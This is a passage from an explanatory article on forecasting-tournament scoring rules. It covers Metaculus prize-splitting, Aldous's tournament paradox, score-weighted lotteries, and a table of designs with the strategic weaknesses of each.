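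Metaculus divides tournament prize money among all forecasters with a positive total Peer score, in proportion to the square of that total. But squaring rewards risk. A certain total of 100 has a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 180 has an average total of only 90 but an average square of 16,200. Metaculus calls the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. That is reasonable for forecasters with a large expected total, because one risky forecast changes their average square very little. Forecasters whose total is close to zero have more to gain from taking risks.

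Even if everyone is honest, the winner may not be the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which contestants' typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, because the best forecasters all made nearly the same forecasts, while some of the many weaker ones happened to err toward the actual outcomes. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made substantial errors. Aldous assumed that errors were independent, but real forecasters often read the same news and make the same mistakes.

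### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, so it can't respond to every small change in a forecast. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores improve a forecaster's chance of winning. With *n* forecasters and one question, the chance is

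1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average of the others' scores),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. For several questions, the organiser averages these chances.

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the less confident forecaster's chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Given her 80% belief, that averages 50.5%. If she says 95% instead, the average falls to 49.4%, so exaggerating no longer helps her. The organiser can also treat each skipped question as a forecast of the baseline, *b*. A forecaster who knows a question's baseline then never does better by skipping it than by forecasting honestly.

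But skill hardly affects who wins. With *n* contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among 300 contestants has less than a 1% chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

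Separate lotteries can take a very large number of questions to identify the better forecaster. In Aldous's simulations of 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 5 percentage points had a better total score than one with a typical error of 10 points 77% of the time. With separate lotteries, she would win only about 53% of the time, and it would take roughly 10,000 questions to reach 77%. An organiser who mainly wants to identify good forecasters may therefore prefer an ordinary ranking over many questions and accept some exaggeration in the forecasts.

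Sempere and Lawsen also suggest lotteries, but point out that people may care more about the reputation that comes with a high rank than about the money. A lottery for the prize doesn't help much if the site also publishes a ranking.

### Designs and their weaknesses

| Design | When skipping helps | Other ways to gain without knowing more |
|---|---|---|
| Average over answered questions | When the expected score is worse than the forecaster's average | Wait until the outcome is obvious, if late forecasts count fully |
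| Total, with 50% for skipped questions | Only if her forecast would be further from the truth than 50% | Answer many easy questions; copy the crowd |
| Total, with a base rate for skipped questions | Only if her forecast would be further from the truth than the base rate | Look up a better base rate; copy the crowd |
| Total relative to the average of others' scores | When others know more and their forecasts are hidden | Copy the crowd once it is visible; open extra accounts that forecast badly |
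| Total relative to the crowd forecast's own score | When the crowd knows more and its forecast is hidden | Withhold information from the crowd |
| Average Peer score with a minimum coverage of 30 | After reaching the minimum, when the expected score is below her average | Copy the crowd until reaching the minimum |
| Difficulty-adjusted average with 95% coverage | On at most 5% of questions, if her forecast would be worse than 50% | Copy the market forecast |
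| Prize for the highest rank | When she is ahead and wants to protect her lead | Exaggerate forecasts to stand out |
| Lottery weighted by score | Only if her forecast would be further from the truth than the baseline | Enter under several names to get more chances |
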